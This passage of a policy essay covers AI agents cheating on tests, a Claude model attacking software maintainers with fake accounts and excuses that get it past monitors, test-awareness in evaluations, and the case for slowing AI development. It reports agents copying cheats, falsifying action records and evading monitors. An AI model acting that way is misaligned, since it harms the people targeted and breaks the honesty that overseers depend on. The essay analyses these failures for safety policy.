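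Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and two after a second. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, however, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

These experiments cover one narrow kind of work, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The cheating also did not always last, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. A smaller result is probably the most worrying for anyone trying to predict behaviour. When the instructions included one extra sentence, stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated without having seen another agent do so. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when they had an empty record and the sentence was left out. A tester could easily omit that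 sentence and conclude that the model was honest.

### Looking for hidden aims

One way to detect a hidden aim is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about cheating, so this would have worked on them. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents aimed to falsify the records of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsification, all of it small in scale. But the agents did not seem inclined to alter their written reasoning.

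Mythos 5 is a harder case, because its reasoning often presented the attack as permitted. It repeatedly described the maintainer as a simulated character whom the designers had planted in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument for this conclusion. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the world was fake, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. All the bad arguments favoured continuing the attack.

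The researchers call this motivated reasoning. A monitor that looks for bad intentions misses it because the reasoning describes a legitimate exercise. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed one of the company's earlier incidents for this reason.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably trying to finish its assigned task rather than pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI's agents also seem to have been trying to pass a test. Neither incident is evidence that a model has a secret long-term plan. But if poor excuses can get an attack past a monitor, that monitor would be unlikely to catch a model that deliberately hid its intentions.

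Developers can also put a model in a tempting situation and watch what it does, but this works only if the model behaves as it would outside the test. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack because nobody seems to be at risk, which makes the test exaggerate the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a model may behave well if it suspects that someone is checking its alignment.

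UK AISI encountered both problems when it built 100 simulated scenarios resembling the July incident and ran eight models through them several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
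| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect score mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same inclinations would probably do worse, and OpenAI's models did get worse, from 0% to 7% to 32%. That rise is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. GPT-6 Astra might be more careful with targets it accepted as real.

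That possibility offers limited comfort, because models sometimes treat real work as a simulation too. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found reasoning of this kind in 0.76% of its internal traffic. At that rate, a company running a million agent tasks would have 7,600 cases.

Among the Anthropic models tested, Mythos 5 attacked most often, and it raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models hardly attacked at all but raised that possibility much more often, so UK AISI could not tell whether they had become safer or better at recognising tests. Compulsory testing under a treaty would face the same problem, which would get worse as models improved.

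### What outsiders get to see

About every six months, Anthropic publishes an argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the danger from misaligned models as "low". The February rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

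This reason for calm is temporary. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. It acknowledges two weaknesses in this argument: abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and models might be aware of being tested more often than it believes. Human-level AI would by definition have abilities that current models lack, so the case for its safety would have to rest on the safeguards and alignment training that METR found unconvincing.

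The review also shows how much outsiders depend on the company. Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", since they had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

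METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The two organisations looked at the same private evidence and could not settle whether the models had crossed that threshold.

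Anthropic heavily redacted METR's companion study on how fast AI is accelerating the company's research. It said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This worry is reasonable and will persist, because the details that would convince an outsider are often the ones a competitor would most want.

Access has improved all the same. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within weeks of the attack. But the investigators came at the company's invitation and on agreed terms, and they did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack. (Proposals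 to place evaluators permanently inside companies belong with the question of how to check compliance.)

### Where control is improving

The best evidence against a widening gap is the behaviour of newer Claude models. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in June. By late October, UK AISI had tested Opus 5.5 on the same kind of scenario and recorded an attempted-attack rate of zero, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. If training produced that improvement, Anthropic corrected a serious fault in less than five months. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training was the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

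Vaid's results support the more hopeful reading. In all 84 cases where Opus 5.5 saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. Two research teams with quite different set-ups have therefore found the model well behaved. But Vaid did not check whether the model suspected it was being tested. Vaid also cites another study in which Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a developer's lead in this respect can evidently change from one model to the next.

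Even without the problem of awareness, a model that never attacks in 300 independent runs could still have a true attack rate as high as about 1% (the usual rule for zero events is three divided by the number of runs). UK AISI's 300 runs of Opus 5.5 came from 100 scenarios repeated three times, so they provide somewhat less evidence than 300 separate scenarios would. They are enough to show that Opus 5.5 is far better than Mythos 5 in these tests, but they cannot rule out a fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks, which a company running millions of tasks would encounter regularly.

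Progress in formal verification could make the software that contains an AI system much harder to break. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, for example that no input can make it crash in a certain way. It used to be extremely slow. Proving the core of one small operating system, seL4, correct took 20 person-years. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A simple program can check such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

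The proofs apply to the software that contains the AI system, not to the system itself. Nobody knows how to write "pursues what its users intend" as a mathematical property, so Claude can't yet prove this about itself. The proofs also cover only the properties somebody thought to state. A proof that a library has no memory errors would not have stopped an agent with an open internet connection from deceiving a maintainer.

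AI also does a growing part of safety research. UK AISI used Claude Opus 5 both to run its simulated scenarios and to classify what the other models did in them. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, which would take a person about 77 working years at one minute each. The wider search found no further incidents as serious as the four already known.

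This work is harder to check than a proof. In UK AISI's replay, Opus 5 was one of the models that attacked in circumstances it called harmful, and it too gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. It may well recognise another model's excuses better than its own, but a reviewer that shares a fault with the models it reviews could overlook that fault every time. People can check a sample of its verdicts, but this catches common errors more easily than rare ones. Whether slowing development would help also depends a good deal on how much this research would gain from extra time.

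### Can anyone measure the lag?

There are several rough scales for AI ability, such as METR's time horizons, but none for control, and the usual substitutes measure something else. The claim that control lags behind ability therefore can't be checked by plotting both on one chart.

Spending and staff numbers are the easiest to count, but they measure effort rather than results. They also depend on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could classify the cost as either safety or product spending. Head counts become less informative each month as AI takes over more of the work. If the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report also applied to safety research, ten people would now do work that used to take 120, but they would still be counted as ten.

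The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, updated in summer 2026, grades companies on their safety practices. The grades help readers compare companies and may embarrass the worst into improving. But a company can adopt every recommended practice and still not know how to align a much more capable model. A steady grade can also hide a growing gap between safety practices and AI's abilities, because practices that were adequate for last year's models may not be adequate for this year's. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which gives a company with a poor grade an easy reason to dismiss the index.

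Expert panels can take more into account. The UN's scientific panel on AI issued a warning in September 2026, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that models were recognising tests more often, which UK AISI's results have since confirmed. But panels are better at identifying a problem than at showing how fast it is growing, because warnings from different years can't be compared numerically. They are also slow. The safety report came out in February, five months before the two attacks that changed many researchers' view of what agents would do.

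The number of known incidents depends on how hard people look, so counting them is less objective than it seems. Anthropic knew of three break-ins, then found a fourth when it searched more transcripts. The extra one was as much evidence of a better search as of a worse model. Attack rates on a fixed set of scenarios, like those in the table above, are probably the best measure available because they allow comparison between models and over time. But they cover only one kind of misconduct, and they become less reliable as models get better at recognising the scenarios.

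A cruder test is whether the argument that a model is safe would still hold if the model were much more capable. METR's review implies that it would not for Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026. That is enough to support the premise for anyone who expects human-level AI in 2027 or 2028, because safeguards would have to go from unconvincing to dependable in about two years, while the tests used to judge them were becoming less reliable. It supports the premise much less for someone who expects human-level AI around 2040, because the methods would have more than a decade to mature, and the fall in attacks between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 gives some reason to hope they will.

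## Would slowing AI development make it safer?

Slowing AI development makes it safer only if safety research continues at full speed while capabilities work slows, and if most of the leading developers take part. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks shows how much these conditions matter. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

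### What the extra time is for

Finding out why a model misbehaved can take months. UK AISI had investigated Mythos 5's July attack by late October 2026, but by then Anthropic had at least three newer models. Safety researchers often study the faults of a model that already has a successor. If development were slower, they could understand one generation of models, and developers could correct its training, before the next one arrived.

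Slowing AI development would also give legislatures and regulators more time, and AI can do little to speed them up. For example, Anthropic observed in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that more intelligence cannot make an election happen sooner.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk from AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do all three, so researchers can learn a great deal from them about what goes wrong and how to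 prevent it.

Amodei changed his mind for two reasons. AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could hijack computers across the internet. He still opposes stopping AI development, but he wants developers to take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He adds that frontier developers would keep their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown, though he runs one of those developers and has an interest in that conclusion.

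The Anthropic Institute, the part of Anthropic that published *When AI builds itself*, argued in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It was most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which faults that are rare in today's models might grow more common and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control.

The institute also described an experiment that suggests why extra time may be worth more now than in 2023. It addressed whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how much of the performance gap they could close between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

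People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. But if AI can do even part of safety research this quickly, a month's delay allows much more of it than it used to. However, AI also speeds up capability research, so the delay helps little unless something slows that work.

### Learning from today's models

Amodei's old objection that researchers can only study models that exist still has some force. Some faults may appear only in stronger models, and fixes that work on current models may fail on later ones. During a single long pause, researchers could study one generation of models very thoroughly but would learn nothing directly about the next.

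Shorter waits at every generation would deal with much of this. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer test each new version of a model for a minimum period before using it for anything else internally. The period would start at ten days and might rise to ninety, because more capable models have problems that take longer to show up, such as misbehaviour in swarms or on long tasks. Safety researchers would get the new model at once, while the people building its successor would have to wait.

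### Progress that piles up during a pause

A different objection is that a pause only stores up progress. If developers stop training models but continue their research, they find better algorithms and install more chips, and the first model they train afterwards benefits from all of it. annawang calls this an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as a reason to delay the use of new models rather than their training.

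AI capabilities could jump sharply after a pause. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a model trained after a one-year pause would perform as if it had three times the computing power, even on the same chips. If the developer had also doubled its stock of chips, it would perform as if it had six times as much. After a six-week pause, better algorithms alone would have the same effect as about 13% more computing power.

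After a jump of this kind, progress would at worst return to the path it would have followed without the pause, so the jump would not by itself make dangerous AI arrive earlier. But researchers would have lost the intermediate models, in which they might have found a problem while it was still small, and society would have less time to adjust to each step. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position, but thinks pacing might avoid this because it lets governments choose the speed of development.

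The remedy is to slow the research as well as the training. A government could limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research, or forbid researchers from using the newest models to build the next ones. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) write that limits on computing power take effect immediately, while restrictions on the use of new models do more in the long run. They would ideally combine the two. Either policy also needs to end gradually, because if a government lifted a limit on computing power all at once, companies could immediately turn all their new chips to capability research.

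### Who takes the lead?

A company that pauses alone can delay a dangerous capability by no more than its lead over the next company. Suppose company A would reach the capability in December 2027 and company B in March 2028. If A pauses for six months, the capability still arrives in March, and B is now ahead. If both pause for six months, it arrives in June. Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company acting alone can cause very little delay.

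Employees of these companies have made the same complaint. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

Losing the lead matters more if the company that takes it is less careful. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called RogerDearnaley gives the example of a company that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it moves quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. For that company, stopping alone is a bad bet. A responsible company might well reason this way, but every company can believe it is the careful one, in which case none of them stops.

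Amodei's more positive reason for staying in front, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), is that it also allows a company to lead a "race to the top", in which it adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He concedes that a company can do this from second place, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's attempt to lead also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster, and that even Anthropic's best safety practices are far from adequate. If Mowshowitz is right, a careful company loses less by falling back than Amodei thinks.

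The Anthropic Institute warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. But those developers partly depend on the leaders to catch up. They can train their models on the answers of better ones, a practice called distillation, or steal the leaders' methods. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if US companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

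Moving fast can also cause delays. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks without leaving the company any further behind. Parrack also estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, so its companies could put a good deal of it into safety and still do research as fast as their Chinese competitors. These are good arguments for a modest slowdown, but much weaker ones for a slowdown of many years, because a competitor that is behind can still do its own research once it has nothing left to copy.

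### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to alignment and security work. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress by January.

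The estimate of two to three days comes from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. It rests on the project's forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). To estimate a policy's effect, the forecasters add it to the model and see how much later each milestone arrives. They report the median because the results vary widely with the assumptions.

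In this case, one pretraining run was postponed by six weeks while the rest of the research continued. This delays dangerous capabilities only slightly, because Anthropic's researchers and existing models keep looking for better algorithms, and the January run will use whatever they find. The main loss to capability research is six weeks of help from the new model. On these figures, each week of delay postpones dangerous capabilities by about ten hours.

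Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The August version of the model also failed to predict the autumn's acceleration, so the exact number of days is unreliable. But the estimate would have to be about fifteen times too low for a six-week delay in training to postpone the danger by six weeks.

The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which is to give staff time for safety work. If the staff who changed teams find a serious alignment fault before January, or make the weights much harder to steal, the six weeks will have made AI safer even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. It will be hard for outsiders to judge whether they succeed. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, and nothing Anthropic has published rules this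 out.

### What a coordinated slowdown could gain

Other policies have much larger estimated effects. The table gives estimates from the AI Futures Project and from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the project's model. The cap in the last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Policy | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
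|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | Fully automated AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| From January 2027, capability research gets at most 15% of computing power | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

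Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. A two-week wait slows development more than a six-week delay in training because it applies to every new model. Each model is then later to start helping with research on the next one, so the delays add up. They remain fairly short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

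The 15% cap has a much larger effect because it slows the research itself. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical example, a company cuts capability research from 64% to 19% of its computing power and raises other research, which includes safety, from 4% to 11%. Most of the rest then goes to customers. Larsen and Dean published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any of its details.

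No company could slow down alone for long. Competitors only a few months behind would probably overtake a company that cut its capability research by two thirds for a year, but if every company made the same cut, none would lose its place. The Anthropic Institute says a meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts and ends the pause and who decides. The Institute expects that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so.

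Some of the benefit of slowing AI development may come from extra safety research rather than from the delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model in which a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly at the beginning, reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the initial danger was smaller. With the same loss of service to customers, the best policy that also cut capability research produced a probability within one percentage point of these results. One reason is that slower progress gives safety research more time but also leaves the world exposed for longer at each level of danger.

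The percentages depend on how quickly computing power produces safety knowledge, a rate Gan had to assume. Gan also sets a deadline for every capability milestone, so the model can't show what a ten-year slowdown would achieve. It does suggest that a short slowdown would achieve much less without extra safety research than with it.

The largest disagreement is over whether a year would be enough. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's waiting period would not provide even the year or two he hopes for. Lifland thinks many years are necessary to make the risk very small, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040.

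How long a slowdown needs to last also determines who has to take part. Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If one extra year is enough, US companies might gain most of it by slowing down together, especially if their Chinese competitors had less to copy. A slowdown of five or ten years would also need China's agreement.

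## How long a delay would be worth its cost?

Delaying more capable AI means people go without its benefits in the meantime. If superintelligence would cure most diseases, the losses include the lives of people who die waiting for it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the most detailed attempt to weigh these losses against the gain in safety, finds that the best delay for people alive today is usually a few years at most, and often none. The best delay is much longer when the calculation includes future generations.

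### Now or never

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so living without superintelligence is not safe either.

The simplest version of the model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence at once or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left (a world life expectancy of about 73, minus a median age of a little over 30). With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

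(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, and the quality of a year of life is q₀ before and q₁ after. If life afterwards is both longer and twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life and leaves its quality unchanged, the limit falls to about 33%.

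A reader took the 97% as a risk Bostrom would accept. Bostrom replied in the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this would be highly misleading. The figure marks only the point at which average life expectancy stops rising, and it ignores the option of launching later, when the danger may be smaller.

### Waiting while the risk falls

In the next version, safety research reduces the risk over time, so that a launch after t years kills everyone with probability p₀e^(−rt). The starting risk is p₀, and r is the rate at which it falls. The expected number of remaining life-years is

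E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it, the chance that it succeeds and the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

Suppose the risk starts at 30% and falls by 22% of its current value each year (r = 0.25). At the start, waiting lowers the risk at a rate of 7.5 percentage points a year. It also lowers people's chance of a much longer life by about 1.7 points a year, because 2.5% of people die annually and would have had a 70% chance of that longer life. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to 8.8%, which takes 4.9 years.

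If r is 1, the risk falls by 63% a year, and the best delay is only 2.5 years because safety research removes most of the risk so quickly. If r is 0.05, waiting initially lowers the risk by 1.5 points a year, less than the 1.7 needed to justify it, so the best delay is zero. The best delay is longest for values of r between these two, but with a starting risk of 30% it never exceeds about 5.2 years.

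Missing the best launch date by several years loses only part of the gain from waiting. With r at 0.25, life expectancy is 980 years with an immediate launch, 1,134 with the best delay of 4.9 years, and 1,072 with a delay of ten years. Any delay shorter than about 14 years is better than none.

If the starting risk is 30%, a five-year delay adds 258 years of life expectancy when the rate of safety progress, r, is 1 and 154 years when r is 0.25, but subtracts only 28 years when r is 0.05. A modest delay is therefore a good bet for someone who doesn't know how fast safety research will progress, even if they care only about people now alive. If the starting risk is 5%, delay is a bad bet. With r at 0.25, the risk would have to be above 8.8% for delay to be worthwhile, and waiting five years would cut life expectancy by about 8%.

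### Impatience and caution

Most people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate, typically 3% a year, added to the denominator of the formula for p*. Discounting makes the centuries after a successful launch less valuable and so favours waiting. In the example where r is 0.05, it raises the best delay from zero to 5.2 years.

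A better quality of life after launch favours launching sooner, but only up to a point. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, launching at 30% risk would be premature with r at 0.25 and a 3% discount rate. The best delay would be two years, because people would want the best possible chance of reaching that life.

People are also reluctant to gamble with the years they expect to live. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Bostrom models this by valuing each additional year of life slightly less than the one before, using a rate from studies in health economics.

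The table gives some of the resulting delays. Each column keeps the assumptions of the column to its left and adds one more.

| Starting risk and how much it falls each year | Life-years only | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good after launch | Extra years worth progressively less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling 10% | None | None | None | None |
| 20%, falling 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
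| 50%, falling 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 95%, falling 10% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |

The results are stable when safety research makes rapid progress. When progress is slow, they depend heavily on how people value their own futures, as the third row shows. The risk at the calculated launch date can also be high. In the last column, where the starting risk is 50% and falls 10% a year, the launch comes after 8.4 years with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

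### Saving the pause for the end

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after human-level AI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, that system is five years away, and until then the risk falls by 5% a year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that.

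In this scenario, Bostrom finds that the best pause after the system exists is nine months if the risk started at 20%, and 1.3 years if it started at 50%. If developers could also shorten the five years before the system exists, the best choice in both cases would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

That advice is hard to reconcile with a treaty that halts development before human-level AI. But the four-month burst of progress is an assumption, and Amodei thinks today's models already show researchers much of what goes wrong. If he is right, some of the gain is available now. A late pause is also the hardest kind to arrange, because each developer would be closest to its goal and most afraid of losing it. Governments that wanted the option would have to prepare it in advance, even if they never used it early.

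Tests can improve the choice of date. When Bostrom adds imperfect safety tests to this scenario and leaves the starting risk unknown, the average pause grows from 1.3 to 3.2 years and the average risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%. In another scenario the tests shorten the pause by two years, because good results allow an earlier launch. A delay that ends when the evidence is good enough is therefore better than one with a fixed end date, provided that those in charge act on the evidence. (Whether to wait for evidence before making rules at all is a separate question.)

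### Counting people who are not yet born

All these figures count only people alive today, so a launch that kills everyone counts as about eight billion deaths, and the loss of all later generations counts for nothing. In a simpler model, which D. Binder published in 2021 and Bostrom summarises, the goal is to maximise humanity's chance of surviving. Ordinary deaths don't count against waiting, because new people are born. The drawback of waiting is the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first.

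The best moment to launch comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals this background risk. With the same falling risk as before, the chance of a successful launch grows at a proportional rate of r × p ÷ (1 − p). Setting this equal to a yearly background risk b gives

p* = b ÷ (b + r).

This is Bostrom's formula with b in place of m₀ and m₁ set to zero. The table compares the two for a starting risk of 30%, with b at 0.1% a year.

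| Rate r (yearly fall in risk) | Existing people: best delay and risk at launch | Humanity's survival: best delay and risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (5%) | None, 30% | 55 years, 2% |
| 0.25 (22%) | 4.9 years, 8.8% | 17 years, 0.4% |
| 1 (63%) | 2.5 years, 2.4% | 5.7 years, 0.1% |

Slow progress is a reason to hurry in the middle column but a reason to wait for decades in the last one. The long delays depend on a low background risk. If b were 1% a year, perhaps because current kinds of AI had made biological weapons easier to build, the 17 years would shrink to eight. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* makes the general point that delay tends to reduce the total danger if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined.

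Most people care about both the people alive today and the survival of the species. A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated the best delay if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%, and the life expectancy of those who made the sacrifice is still 1,008 years. A small sacrifice allows a long delay because, as in the earlier example, life expectancy changes slowly around its peak.

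Another reader objected that if earlier generations had followed the existing-people rule, they would have staked humanity's future on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that he doesn't think the rule is correct on its own, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the future. That is true, but a government can spend less on future people and still care whether there are any.

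Olle Häggström, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, is less forgiving in *Full speed ahead!* He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing the analysis for people alive today now and leaving the analysis for future generations to a future that may never come. Bostrom does state this restriction in the paper's subtitle and early in the text. But a politician who hears only about the effects on people alive today would not learn that the decision also determines whether future generations will exist.

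### What would people go without?

A delay would postpone other benefits besides longer life, including faster economic growth. In the economist Charles Jones's model from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom also summarises, AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner chooses how long to keep it running. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

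A one-off version of the choice, much simpler than Jones's model, shows why. Suppose people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it, and AI could multiply their consumption by ten at some risk of killing them. If doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them, they should accept a risk of up to 28%. If doubling it cuts that value to a quarter, the limit is 13%. Multiplying consumption by fifty raises the first limit to 39% but the second only to 14%. In the second case, no amount of wealth could justify a risk above one in seven, because people who are already comfortable have a lot to lose and gain little from consuming more.

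Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra goods do, since each year gives people more time to enjoy what they have. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years, it would be worth a risk of up to 50% by a simple count of life-years, however little people valued extra goods. This is why adding medical benefits to Jones's model greatly increases the risk the planner should accept. The case against a long delay therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

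Most draft treaties would leave current AI in use and restrict more capable successors, so people would keep the benefits they already have. A delay would postpone the benefits of those successors, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Nobody can measure these benefits in advance, so large estimates of what a delay would forgo rest on forecasts, as do large estimates of the danger.

Bostrom expects little help from medicine before superintelligence, because even if slightly weaker AI made discoveries, clinical trials and worldwide distribution would take years. The same delays would presumably slow a superintelligence's cures, although the model assumes that mortality falls on the day of the launch. That assumption has little effect on the result. If treatments arrived ten years after every launch, the best delay in the main example would still be 4.9 years, because an earlier launch would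 bring the treatments earlier.

### Is 1,400 years the right prize?

Several readers called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point. A larger number would change little. Even assuming everlasting life only shortens the best delay in the main example from 4.9 years to 4.8.

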